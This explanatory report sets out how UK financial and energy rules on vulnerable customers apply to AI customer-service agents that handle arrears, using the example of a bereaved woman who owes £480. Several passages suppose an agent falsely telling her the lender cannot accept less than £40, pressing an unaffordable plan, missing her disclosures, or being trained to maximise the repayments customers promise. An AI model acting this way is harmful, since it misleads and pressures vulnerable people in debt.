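# AI agents and legal duties to vulnerable customers in finance and utilities

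## What are customer-service agents, and who is a vulnerable customer?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that converses and takes actions, such as setting up a payment plan or adding a note to an account. Banks, lenders, debt collectors, and energy and water suppliers are starting to use agents, or preparing to, for conversations about bills and arrears. These firms owe particular care to vulnerable customers, people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. In Britain, most of the rules on that care come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which covers financial firms, and Ofgem, which covers energy companies.

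Suppose a woman has missed her last three monthly payments and owes £480. She opens the chat window on the firm's website and asks whether she can clear the debt at £30 a month. She adds that she is sorry for the delay, but her husband died in the spring and he used to deal with the bills. She asks only about the payment plan and mentions the death only as part of her apology. A member of staff might ask how she is managing, or might simply set up the plan. An AI agent could also do either, and which it does depends a good deal on how the firm built it.

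### How an account-servicing agent works

An AI customer-service agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. Developers train the model on very large amounts of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. On its own, the model cannot see or change a customer's account. The firm gives it both abilities through the surrounding software.

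Before the customer types anything, the agent's software places written instructions, a page or more of ordinary prose, at the start of the text that the model will process. The instructions might set the tone, list the questions to ask before offering a plan, and explain what to do if a customer mentions illness, debt elsewhere or a death. When the customer's message arrives, the model receives the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools available. The instructions make some replies much more likely than others, but they do not guarantee any particular reply.

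The model can output either a message to the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools. Here the first request would probably be for the account record, once ordinary software has checked who she is. The software runs the query and adds the result to the text: £480 owed, three payments missed, no note of any special need. The model then runs again on the updated text. Nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the firm stores it and feeds it back to the model, so a note on the account may be the only way news of her husband's death reaches the next person or program that deals with her.

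Other tools make changes, such as creating a payment plan, pausing collection letters or writing the note. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review the FCA's board commissioned, Mills (2026) treats this connection to tools and permissions as the point at which AI moves from supporting an action to taking it. Mills argues that a system's significance to a regulator depends on what the firm lets it do, how much it decides without a person, and where a person must approve its actions.

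Firms limit what the tools can do, and they can write these limits into the program code, where nothing the model writes can override them. Suppose the plan tool rejects any plan longer than twelve months. At £30 a month the woman needs sixteen months, so the tool refuses, and the model may then offer her £40 a month instead. The limit has worked as intended, but she may be unable to afford the new instalment. Limits also cannot catch omissions. If the agent overlooks the remark about her husband, there is no action to block. The firm needs something else for this, such as a separate program that scans every message for signs of bereavement and stops the conversation when it finds one. That program will also miss some cases and raise false alarms.

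The last component is handover, in which the agent passes a conversation and its context to a human member of staff. A handover may start because the customer asks for a person, because a fixed rule applies, or because the model's output triggers one. The context passed on matters as much as the trigger. If the member of staff receives only a name and a balance, the woman has to explain the death again. Firms caused this kind of distress well before they had agents. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes a man who tried to look after his sick partner's current account and had to repeat the story on every call because the bank gave him no single point of contact.

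A scripted chatbot looks much like an agent to the customer, but it matches her words or menu choices to branches that someone wrote in advance. If the script has a branch for "died", she reaches the bereavement page every time. If she writes that she has been on her own since April, she probably gets the payments page, or an apology that the system did not understand. An agent can respond to a far wider range of phrasing, which is its main attraction when people disclose things indirectly. But it is less consistent. The same model can answer similar questions differently, as Mills notes, and a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

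Other software only advises staff. It may process a call and suggest a reply, or flag on the collector's screen that the caller has mentioned a death. A person then speaks to the customer and makes the change to the account. This keeps human judgement in the conversation, but it is not a complete safeguard, because reviewers who have too much work or too little information tend to rely on the suggestions on screen.

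An agent is probably capable enough to handle the woman's case, since arranging a payment plan takes minutes. Mills cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that the longest software tasks leading models can finish alone about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours by February 2026. But a success rate of one half, though useful for measuring progress, would be far too low for customer service, and good average performance may hide failures in the unusual cases where a customer has most to lose.

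### The autonomy spectrum

Firms vary in how much they delegate, and Mills describes this range by the role left to the human. The five roles range from the operator of a tool to the observer of a system that acts by itself. Mills's examples for firms range from drafting computer code to resolving customer service cases from start to finish. The table applies the roles to debt collection.

| Human role | Division of work | Example in debt collection |
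|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool, on demand | A collector asks for a summary of the account before ringing the customer |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | Collector and software build up a budget during the call, revising it as the customer answers |
| Consultant | The AI compares options and recommends; the person guides and decides | The software recommends a payment plan; the collector, who has heard about the death, chooses a 60-day pause |
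| Approver | The AI prepares the action; the person authorises it | An agent agrees £30 a month with the customer in a chat, and a collector signs the plan off before it starts |
| Observer | The AI acts within set limits; the person monitors | An agent sets up the plan at once, and staff later review a sample of conversations and any complaints |

In some of Mills's examples, the human in the scheme is the customer, who authorises each step while an agent moves savings to a better account. On that reading, the woman with the £480 debt would approve her own payment plan. Her click would give consent, but she would not have the protection of a second opinion, and she may be in no state to judge whether £40 a month is wise. For customers in arrears, it is more useful to ask what role the firm's own staff play.

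Mills expects firms to automate routine and reversible tasks first, and to keep human approval for those with more serious consequences. A payment plan is hard to classify this way because the firm can easily cancel it, but a customer who has borrowed elsewhere at a high rate to keep up the instalments cannot so easily undo the loan. Mills also says that a firm cannot just declare that there is a person "in the loop"; it has to be clear what that person sees, when they can step in and how they record a challenge.

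### What firms had in use by late 2026

The label "agent" is a poor guide to what a firm has deployed. Mills warns that suppliers use it for older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. A more practical test is whether the system can change a customer's account without staff involvement.

Ordinary chatbots and tools for staff were much more common in live service than systems that pass this test. Mills found in July 2026 that financial firms had begun to use agentic AI in customer service, and that some were running more advanced chatbots and exploring voice. But most early deployments kept people in the operator or collaborator role. The review also draws on a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which customer support was the leading front-office use of AI, at 74%, and more than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying some form of agentic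 AI. The survey is global and counts pilots together with deployments, so it cannot show how many British firms let an agent act on a customer's account.

The banks' best-known projects were trials, or preparations for trials. In December 2025, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA ahead of trials with retail customers. The FCA also runs a live testing scheme for AI. Lloyds had announced a pilot for employees, and NatWest was testing agents to investigate complaints. Starling was promising a tool that would set up standing orders and spending trackers when a customer asked for a budget. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected consumer-facing applications to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026. These projects concern budgeting, saving and complaints, which carry less risk than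 negotiating over arrears. PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026) describes AI as central to the bank's strategy up to 2030, but it is unclear from the number of models how many interact with customers.

Energy suppliers already use chatbots. Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, a post written jointly with the Energy Ombudsman, says that households may have spoken to one about an enquiry, a complaint or a tariff, and that some people may not realise they are dealing with AI. It calls for companies to be open about their use of AI and to make a human easy to reach. The post names no supplier and does not distinguish scripted chatbots from agents, so it is evidence that the sector automates conversations, but not that its systems act autonomously.

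### Who counts as vulnerable

The FCA defines a vulnerable customer as someone who, because of their personal circumstances, is "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not act with appropriate care. It groups the characteristics that raise the risk under four drivers:

- health, meaning conditions or illnesses that affect day-to-day tasks;
- life events, such as bereavement, job loss or the end of a relationship;
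- resilience, meaning a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks;
- capability, which covers low confidence with money as well as weak literacy, numeracy, English or digital skills.

The woman's message involves at least two of these. Bereavement is a life event, and a person whose husband always dealt with the bills may have little confidence in dealing with them herself. If she has also lost his income, her resilience is lower. The FCA expects such overlaps and gives bereavement as an example of an event that can later lead to mental ill-health or low resilience.

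A customer can have one of the listed characteristics without being vulnerable. The FCA describes a spectrum of risk on which every customer has a place, and accepts that many people with a listed characteristic will come to no harm. In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 13% of adults with a recent bereavement in the family reported that it had caused them problems with their finances or with financial services, compared with 37% of those who had suffered an income shock. An agent that sent every bereaved customer to a specialist team would therefore send many who neither need nor want it. Some would dislike being singled out, and the FCA advises firms not to use the word "vulnerable" with customers.

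Vulnerability also changes with time. A hospital stay may raise the risk for a few weeks, and long-term unemployment may raise it for years. The effects can also outlast the cause. Ofgem's *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a person who finds a new job after redundancy but still has debt from the months without work. An account may therefore keep a flag after the customer has stopped being vulnerable, or lack one after the customer has become vulnerable. An agent that relies on the record alone will treat some customers according to circumstances that have since changed.

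A firm's own conduct can contribute to a customer's vulnerability. The FCA warns that a borrower who falls ill may turn to more expensive credit if the lender fails to offer suitable forbearance (help such as a pause or a lower instalment). *Vulnerability Strategy 2025* (2025), from the electricity network company UK Power Networks, says that a blind customer is not vulnerable simply because of blindness, but can become so when a utility fails to recognise the need for letters in braille and an accessible smart meter monitor. By this reasoning, an AI agent can make a customer more or less vulnerable. In the FCA's survey, 27% of adults in poor health had found customer service by phone confusing and difficult because of their condition. An unhurried text conversation, available at any hour, could suit some of them better than the call centre does, but the same agent is an obstacle for somebody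 who cannot use a chat window.

Ofgem's definition is similar to the FCA's, except that it compares the consumer with a "typical" domestic customer. A consumer is in a vulnerable situation if personal circumstances and characteristics leave them significantly less able than that customer to protect their interests, significantly more likely to suffer detriment, or likely to suffer it more severely. This comparison is harder to apply when many customers are struggling. Ofgem reports that around 41% of adults found energy bills very or somewhat difficult to afford in early 2024, so difficulty with a bill does not by itself make a customer very different from the typical one. Ofgem's risk factors include bereavement, living alone and a low income, and it notes that harm tends to be more likely and more severe when a person has more than one.

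According to the FCA's latest full survey results, 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in May 2024, down from 52% two years earlier. Low resilience was the most common driver, at 26% of adults, followed by negative life events at 20%, low capability at 17% and poor health at 9%. Of the people with any characteristic, 37% had characteristics under two or more drivers. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the survey takes place almost entirely online, people with severe conditions are less likely to take part, and the FCA left out some sensitive matters, including domestic abuse.

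Among customers in arrears the share must be much higher than half, partly because the survey counts anyone who has missed domestic bills or credit commitments in three of the past six months as being in financial difficulty, which is a form of low resilience. On that measure, the payment record of the woman with the £480 debt was enough to show a characteristic of vulnerability, even without her message. Her message gave the reason for the missed payments, which affects what would help. That might be a pause while she sorts out the estate, a change of name on the account, or only the £30 a month that she asked for.

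## What does the Consumer Duty require of a financial firm that uses an agent?

If the woman's £480 is a credit card debt, the lender must comply with the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. (For an energy debt, Ofgem's rules would apply instead.) The Duty came into force in July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. It holds the lender to the same standard whether a member of staff or an AI agent answers her message.

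Rules in the FCA's Handbook are binding, and the FCA can fine a firm for breaking them. FCA guidance is not binding, so a firm may comply with the underlying rule in another way, though the FCA will generally treat a firm that followed the guidance as having complied. Collections of examples, such as the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), describe good and poor practice at other firms and add no obligations.

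| Text | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 12 and Handbook chapter PRIN 2A | Binding rules, with some guidance between them | The Consumer Duty itself |
| FG22/5 | Guidance | How to comply with the Duty |
| FG21/1 | Guidance | Fair treatment of vulnerable customers |
| CONC 7 | Binding rules, with some guidance between them | Arrears, default and debt recovery in consumer credit |
| PS25/19 | Policy statement introducing binding rules | How firms report complaints to the FCA |
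| Good and poor practice on AI, October 2026 | Examples | How existing rules apply to firms' use of AI |

### Principle 12 and the cross-cutting rules

Principle 12 says that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It does not guarantee a good outcome for every customer. For example, a borrower may fall further behind because she loses her job, through no fault of the lender. Three cross-cutting rules, which apply across all of a firm's retail business, explain in more detail what the principle requires.

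A firm must act in good faith, which the Handbook defines as honesty, fair and open dealing, and conduct in line with what customers can reasonably expect. Taking advantage of a customer's vulnerability is an obvious breach. A less obvious example from the FCA is doing a task faster or better when it benefits the firm than when it benefits the customer, without a good reason. A lender could easily do this with an agent. If the agent can set up a payment plan in a minute but must pass a request to pause collection to a staff queue, the woman gets quick service only when she agrees to pay. A firm can also fail to be honest in a way that is peculiar to agents. When the plan tool rejects £30 a month, the model may write that the lender cannot accept less than £40. If a member of staff could have accepted £30, that statement is false, even though nobody at the lender decided to mislead her.

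A firm must also avoid causing foreseeable harm, whether by action or omission. Harm is foreseeable if the firm could reasonably have anticipated it at the time, so a lender is not in breach merely because an unusual conversation went badly. But if a lender's tests show that its agent misses some indirect mentions of bereavement, the lender can anticipate that the agent will do the same with real customers. The lender must then take reasonable steps, such as adding a second check or routing more conversations to staff, but it does not have to eliminate every error.

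The remaining cross-cutting rule requires a firm to enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. A lender can normally assume the objectives that people usually have for the product, and the rule does not make it the customer's adviser. A cardholder in arrears would usually want to clear the debt while still paying for rent and food. The woman asked about only one option, £30 a month. Supporting her would include telling her about others, such as a pause or a freeze on interest, because she cannot ask for help she doesn't know about.

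### The four outcomes

Under the cross-cutting rules come more detailed ones, grouped under four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

The products and services outcome requires a firm to design a product for a defined group of customers, consider the vulnerabilities common in that group, and regularly review whether the product still meets their needs. The twelve-month limit in the plan tool is best seen as a product design decision. A programmer may have set it for convenience, but it determines which customers can get an affordable plan. An FCA review published in 2025 found that product design staff rarely had training in vulnerability, according to Mondaq's *Delivering good outcomes for vulnerable customers*. Of the firms that trained staff away from the front line, only 54% gave guidance on how vulnerability related to their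 roles. When a firm uses an agent, these staff write the instructions it follows in every conversation.

The FCA looked at this outcome again in July 2026. Tuahene (2026) reports in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* that when firms were asked how they adapted products for vulnerable customers, many described how they identified those customers instead. An agent could make the same mistake by flagging the bereavement on the woman's account and then offering her the standard plan.

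The Duty's price and value outcome requires the amount a customer pays to be reasonable relative to the benefits. For a customer in arrears, this applies mainly to interest and default charges. The consumer credit rules already limit default charges to what is necessary to cover the lender's reasonable costs. If an agent handles a missed payment at a fraction of a human collector's cost, a charge based on the collector's time becomes hard to defend.

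The consumer understanding outcome requires a firm's communications to meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. In the woman's case, repaying £480 at £30 a month takes sixteen months only if the lender freezes interest. If the card keeps charging 2% a month, she will need twenty payments and will pay about £104 in interest. If an agent wrote "sixteen months" without checking whether interest was frozen, the message would sound accurate but leave her unable to compare the plan with anything else. In one-to-one dealings, a firm must also, where appropriate, tailor what it tells the customer and check that the customer has understood. Language models are well suited to this because they can explain the same point several times in different words.

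The Consumer Duty also requires firms to test communications before use where appropriate, which is harder with an agent. A lender can try out a letter on a panel of customers before posting 50,000 copies. An agent writes a new message each time, so the lender can test only samples of what it might write. A partial solution is for ordinary software to insert the figures and the consequences of missing a payment in approved wording, while the model writes the rest. Some customers will struggle even with approved wording. According to Forvis Mazars' *FCA consumer understanding*, the FCA surveyed 38 firms for its 2026 review of consumer understanding and also considered evidence of low confidence with everyday numbers and of firms withdrawing the channels that customers preferred.

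The consumer support outcome deals most directly with customer service. A firm must provide support that meets customers' needs, including those of vulnerable customers, and must not place unreasonable barriers in their way when they make a request, complain or leave. The rules do not prescribe a channel, so a lender may offer most of its support through an agent, but customers need another route if they cannot use the agent or it cannot deal with their problem. On almost any reading, a bereaved customer who asks three times for a person and gets three automated replies has met an unreasonable barrier. Arrears after a death are usually both complex and sensitive. Mills expects AI to improve the availability of support but thinks firms may still need people for complex or sensitive issues.

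Support must also include appropriate friction, meaning steps that slow the customer down enough to consider the options and risks. Firms usually discuss friction when a customer is taking out a loan or moving savings, but it applies equally to a repayment plan, which a grieving customer may accept just to end the conversation. Before the first payment, the lender could send her a plain summary of the plan with an easy way to change the amount.

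### What counts as reasonable

The FCA judges all these obligations by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm carrying on the same activity with the same product, taking account of its customers' needs and characteristics. This standard varies with the product, the customers and the firm's role. Most of a debt collector's customers are in difficulty, so it has to expect vulnerability more often than a firm selling travel money does.

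This standard does not require firms to be perfect, so it will excuse some of an agent's mistakes. A careful human collector would also miss some remarks about a death. But agents can also raise the standard. A call centre that listens to 1% of its calls has little way of knowing that a customer mentioned suicide on one of the others, while a lender whose agent conducts every conversation in writing can search all of them. If other firms start to search such records for signs of vulnerability, a firm that does not will find it harder to defend that choice as prudent.

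### The guidance on vulnerable customers

FG21/1, the FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers, predates the Duty, but Mondaq reports that the FCA decided in its 2025 review that the guidance was still appropriate alongside it. The aim, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA review*, is for vulnerable customers to have outcomes as favourable as those of other consumers. This can require treating them differently. For example, a customer who cannot follow a budget form may need more time and a different format to end up with an equally affordable plan.

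Under FCA guidance, firms should understand what vulnerabilities are common among their customers, give staff the skills to recognise and respond to them, reflect them in products, service and communications, and monitor the results. Binding rules in the Duty now support several of these expectations. Where there are clear signs of vulnerability, staff should encourage the customer to talk about what they need, and should record it so that the customer does not have to explain again. The FCA does not expect staff to diagnose anybody or to question every caller about their health.

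Most of this guidance translates easily into instructions for an agent. The instructions could tell the model to acknowledge the death, ask whether the woman would like help with anything besides the plan, mention the bereavement team and, if she agrees, put a note on the account. But the guidance assumes that front-line staff have judgement and discretion. It recommends training, and emotional support for staff who take distressing calls. A firm cannot send an agent on a training course, and it removes the agent's discretion when it puts hard limits in the tools. An experienced colleague can offer to take over a difficult call. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a rule for when to hand the conversation to a person, which the firm has to write in advance.

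### The rules on arrears and forbearance

The Duty is broad, but a lender dealing with arrears also has to follow a set of much more specific rules, in chapter 7 of the FCA's Consumer Credit sourcebook (CONC 7). They apply to debt collectors too. Under these binding rules, a firm must:

- have clear and effective policies for customers in arrears, and for those it understands or reasonably suspects to be particularly vulnerable;
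- treat customers in arrears or default with forbearance and due consideration, a duty that since November 2024 has extended to customers approaching arrears;
- not pressurise a customer to repay in unreasonably large amounts or an unreasonably short time, or to borrow in order to pay;
- suspend active pursuit of the debt for a reasonable period when the customer says that they, or a debt adviser, are developing a repayment plan;
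- suspend recovery when someone notifies the firm that the customer may lack the mental capacity to deal with the debt, or when the firm ought reasonably to be aware of it.

Examples of forbearance in the accompanying guidance include reducing or freezing interest, deferring the arrears, and accepting token payments for a time. The guidance also suggests that the pause usually last 30 days while someone works out a plan, with a further 30 if they are making progress.

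The twelve-month limit can lead the lender to break the rule against pressure. Offering £40 a month in reply to a request for £30 is not in itself pressure, but if the woman says she cannot manage £40 and the agent repeats the offer because the tool accepts nothing else, the lender is close to breaching the rule or has already breached it. Agreeing to £30 without asking any questions is also risky. People who are embarrassed about a debt sometimes promise more than they can afford, and a plan that leaves her short of rent is poor forbearance even if she proposed the figure herself. The agent therefore needs a rough idea of her income and essential spending before it uses the tool.

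Several of these rules start to apply because of something the customer says, and customers do not use the rulebook's wording. A borrower whose adviser is developing a repayment plan might write that "the lady at Citizens Advice is sorting out my budget", and the firm should then pause active collection. A human collector who missed the remark would mishandle one account, but an agent that consistently missed such remarks would mishandle every similar account until somebody noticed.

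The rule on mental capacity is the hardest to automate. Part of it depends on what the firm "ought reasonably to be aware" of, so a lender cannot avoid it by building an agent that doesn't check for signs of limited capacity. But capacity is specific to a decision and a time, and a confused message may come from a customer with dementia or from one typing on a bus. A lender could reasonably limit the agent to stopping the conversation, suspending collection and handing over to trained staff. Stopping too often would delay help for some customers, but the lender can easily reverse a pause.

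### Monitoring outcomes and reporting complaints

The Duty's binding rules require a firm to have the right procedures and also to monitor what happens to customers and find out whether any group, including vulnerable customers, gets worse results than others. This is called outcome testing. For arrears, a lender could compare how many vulnerable and other customers keep up their plans, miss a payment within three months or have to renegotiate. The firm's board must review the findings at least once a year. If the firm finds it has caused foreseeable harm, it must take appropriate action to put matters right, which may mean paying redress to people who never complained.

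Most of the 29 firms in an FCA study of outcomes monitoring could not show that they effectively monitored and acted on outcomes for vulnerable customers, according to Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers*. A lender that replaces staff with an agent may therefore have no reliable earlier figures to compare the agent's results with. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* drew on this study, a survey of 725 firms, and a study of how seven banks and building societies handled bereavement and powers of attorney. Small firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and deal with harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026).

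Complaints are another source of evidence. Under PS25/19, firms' complaints returns to the FCA will include information on complaints from customers in vulnerable circumstances from 2027. This should make firms easier to compare, but the figures will be hard to interpret because a firm can count a complainant as vulnerable only if it has noticed the vulnerability. A lender whose agent misses most disclosures of vulnerability could report very few such complaints and appear to be doing well.

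The agent also has to recognise a complaint, even if the customer doesn't use the word. Under the FCA's rules, an expression of dissatisfaction about the service is a complaint if the customer alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. A customer who says "This is the fourth time I've had to tell you he's dead" is very probably making a complaint, and an agent that replies with condolences and a payment link has not dealt with it.

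### What the FCA has said about AI

The FCA has consistently declined to write rules specifically for AI. It told Parliament in late 2025 that its approach would remain neutral about technology and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026) reports that the FCA repeated this position in a June 2026 notice and promised examples of good and poor practice later in the year. By December 2025, the FCA was already working with firms on customer-facing AI, including support for debt resolution, through its live testing scheme, according to PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI*.

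Mills gives the fullest assessment of how the Duty applies to AI, and finds that it works effectively while the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, roles in which a person still makes the decision. Firms can then show good outcomes by established methods. When the human only approves what the AI has prepared, it becomes harder to show that the customer understood and consented. When the human is an observer, Mills describes the Duty as under pressure. The AI may make thousands of small decisions over time, one consent at the start may not cover them all, and customers may be harmed before they know it.

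Mills based this on 140 written submissions and on meetings with firms, academics, consumer groups and others. It is an informed judgement about where difficulties will arise, and nobody has yet measured whether customers' outcomes get worse from one role to the next. The concern about thousands of small decisions fits arrears badly. It makes most sense for an agent that continually moves a customer's savings around, whereas a repayment plan is one decision, with a date and an amount, and the lender can find out afterwards whether the customer kept to it. Consent is a smaller problem here than in Mills's examples. The greater danger in an arrears conversation is that the agent overlooks something the customer has said. If the only human is an observer, that person might not read the message until after the plan has started.

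The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October 2026, drawing on its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI testing schemes. An article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The warning matters for vulnerable customers because a lender usually rents its language model from another company. If that company changes the model, an agent that used to respond well to a mention of bereavement may respond differently, even though the lender has changed nothing.

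The examples are not binding, but they may influence firms a good deal. Latham & Watkins advise firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans to test how firms use AI. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn of supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms, though the warning concerns AI in general, not customer-service agents. In November 2026 the FCA followed the examples with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations on agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) notes that this statement leaves regulatory obligations with the firm and its senior managers.

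### Parliament's criticism and the industry's request

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, criticised this approach in its January 2026 report on AI in financial services. It said the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait-and-see" attitude. It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers have to do.

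The FCA agreed to provide more help and kept to its position on rules. It published its October examples before the committee's deadline, but they may not amount to comprehensive and practical guidance. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Examples also carry less weight than the formal guidance in FG21/1 or FG22/5. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas of improvement* (2026) reports that the FCA said an earlier set, on products and services, was meant to help firms learn from each other and not to introduce new requirements.

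Firms mostly agree with the FCA that the rules should not change, and with the committee that firms need more detail on how to apply them. Mills found that respondents did not want changes to the regulatory system but did want clarity on how to interpret it. Latham & Watkins likewise report that firms welcome the absence of AI-specific regulation but find it hard to apply existing rules to untested situations. Firms disagree about what form the clarity should take. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, says in its submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, that some members see value in non-binding examples based on particular scenarios. Others want the FCA to clarify only where there is evidence of a clearly defined problem.

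Firms want examples that are definite enough to rely on but do not restrict them, which is difficult to provide. If the FCA wrote that an agent should always hand over a conversation in which a customer mentions a recent death, lenders would know what to do, but most would soon treat the sentence as a rule. Telling firms only to consider when a handover is appropriate would leave them free to decide but teach them almost nothing. Vulnerable customers would benefit more from the definite version, at least in the few situations where a mistake could be serious and the right response is fairly clear.

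### Does a technology-neutral duty need to change?

There is a good argument for leaving the Duty as it is. The Duty concerns what happens to customers, so a lender that pushes a bereaved woman into an unaffordable plan breaks the same rules whether it uses a collector, a letter or an agent. A rule about AI would need a definition of AI, and firms would have an incentive to build systems that fell just outside it. Such a rule would also date quickly. The Mills Review counted more than 20 new frontier models between its start in late 2025 and its publication in July 2026, and a rule designed around the chatbots of 2025 would by now cover some of the wrong risks.

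All of this shows that the Duty covers agents, but not that a lender can work out from it how good an agent has to be. The standard of the prudent firm normally draws on what competent firms already do, and there is hardly any established practice for agents that handle arrears. Any practice that develops may be a poor guide, because many lenders will rent models from the same few providers. If those models miss the same kinds of disclosure from customers, each lender will find that its agent performs about as well as the others, even though they all share the fault.

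Some rules in CONC 7 are neutrally worded but may still assume that a person is doing the work, because they depend on what a firm "understands" or "reasonably suspects". If a customer tells a human collector that their husband has died, the lender plainly has that information, but if an agent processes the same sentence and does nothing with it, no person at the lender knows. The sensible reading is that a firm ought to be aware of what customers write to it, since otherwise firms could use automation to avoid knowing what customers had told them. The FCA could confirm this in a sentence of guidance.

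A more serious difficulty is that monitoring outcomes reveals harm only after it has happened, and an unaffordable repayment plan may take months to fail. That delay is tolerable when the cause is one badly trained collector, but a faulty instruction in an agent affects every conversation from the first day, so the lender needs to find it before launch. The Duty does impose some obligations before launch, such as testing communications, and a lender that used an untested agent in arrears conversations would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. But neither the Duty nor CONC 7 specifies how much testing is enough.

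The rules can therefore probably stay as they are, but the guidance needs revising. FG21/1 is the obvious place to start, because it describes in detail how a good member of staff responds to a vulnerable customer. A lender building an agent can copy much of that description into the agent's instructions, but FG21/1 does not specify what share of disclosures of vulnerability the agent may miss, or which ones it must always pass to a person.

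## What must energy and water suppliers do for vulnerable customers?

If the woman's £480 is for gas and electricity, her supplier must follow its licence conditions, the binding rules that come with permission to sell energy in Great Britain. Gas and electricity suppliers hold separate licences, but the conditions on vulnerable customers are almost identical. The full conditions of the two licences run to more than 1,000 pages, according to Ofgem's *Supply licence simplification* (2026). Only a few of these conditions would be relevant to an agent that handles arrears, but they can determine whether a household keeps its heating.

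On 30 October 2026, Ofgem decided to remove outdated conditions from the gas and electricity supply licences and gather the definitions in one place (*Proposed changes to simplify the gas and electricity supply licence*, 2026). The changes take effect at least 56 days after the decision, so no earlier than 25 December (*Notice of statutory consultation on a proposal to modify the standard conditions*, 2026). Ofgem intends to reorganise the rules without changing their meaning, so the duties described here should stay the same. A supplier that has copied licence text into an agent's instructions will still need to check it against the new version.

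### The conditions that apply to arrears

Some conditions specify exactly what a supplier must do, while others set a principle, such as treating customers fairly, and let the supplier decide how to meet it. A firm building an agent also has to consider whether the facts on an account are enough to determine what a condition requires, or whether someone has to weigh the customer's circumstances.

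| Condition | Trigger | Required action | Fixed or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: fair treatment | Any dealing with a household customer | Act fairly, give accurate information, seek to identify vulnerable customers and take their situation into account | Judgment |
| 26: Priority Services Register | A customer may need extra services because of age, health, disability or another vulnerable situation | Offer a place on the register and provide suitable services | Judgment |
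| 27: payment difficulty | The supplier knows, or has reason to believe, that a customer is struggling to pay | Offer ways to pay, including instalments, and advice on using less energy | Fixed offer, but spotting the difficulty takes judgment |
| 27: ability to pay | The supplier sets an instalment | Take all reasonable steps to find out what the customer can afford, and take it into account | Judgment |
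| 27: winter disconnection, pensioners | The supplier knows, or has reason to believe, that a customer of pension age lives alone, or only with other pensioners or children | Do not disconnect for debt from October to March | Fixed prohibition |
| 27: winter disconnection, others at risk | The household includes someone of pension age, disabled or chronically sick | Take all reasonable steps to avoid disconnecting from October to March | Judgment |
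| 28: prepayment without consent, highest risk | The household is in a "Do not install" group | Do not install | Fixed prohibition |
| 28: prepayment without consent, other risks | The household is in a "Further assessment needed" group | Assess whether prepayment would be safe and reasonably practicable | Judgment |

The fair treatment condition covers every message an agent sends. A supplier breaks it by doing something likely to harm a customer, unless the harm would be reasonable in the circumstances. The supplier must also seek to identify vulnerable customers, not just respond when customers say they are vulnerable. If the woman's supplier never asks how she is managing, it can't rely on her not having told it.

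The Priority Services Register is a list of customers who need extra help. Services include bills in braille or large print, a password to help the customer recognise genuine callers, and sending bills to a relative. Network companies also keep registers, which they use to warn and support people during power cuts. The suppliers' licence condition, which originated in replacement text proposed by Ofgem (2016), requires them to look for eligible customers and promote the register. Adding a customer who agrees is one of the safer tasks to give an AI agent, because a needless entry does little harm and the greater risk is that the agent never offers to add them.

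Billing data usually shows payment difficulty before the customer mentions it. Since December 2023, suppliers have had to contact customers who miss two monthly payments in a row or one quarterly payment. The woman has missed three, so her supplier should have contacted her before she opened the chat window. Ordinary software can start that contact by counting missed payments, but it cannot assess whether the conversation that follows gives her a real chance to explain.

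Once the supplier sets an instalment, the ability-to-pay rules apply. Under these rules, the supplier should deal with customers case by case, use the information it already has about them, check that they understand the arrangement and monitor the plan afterwards. It should also link staff incentives to successful outcomes for customers, not to the value of repayments. Incentives matter for AI agents too, because developers choose what to reward when they train or adjust them. Rewarding an agent for the amount customers promise to repay in each conversation would recreate the incentive that the rule is meant to remove.

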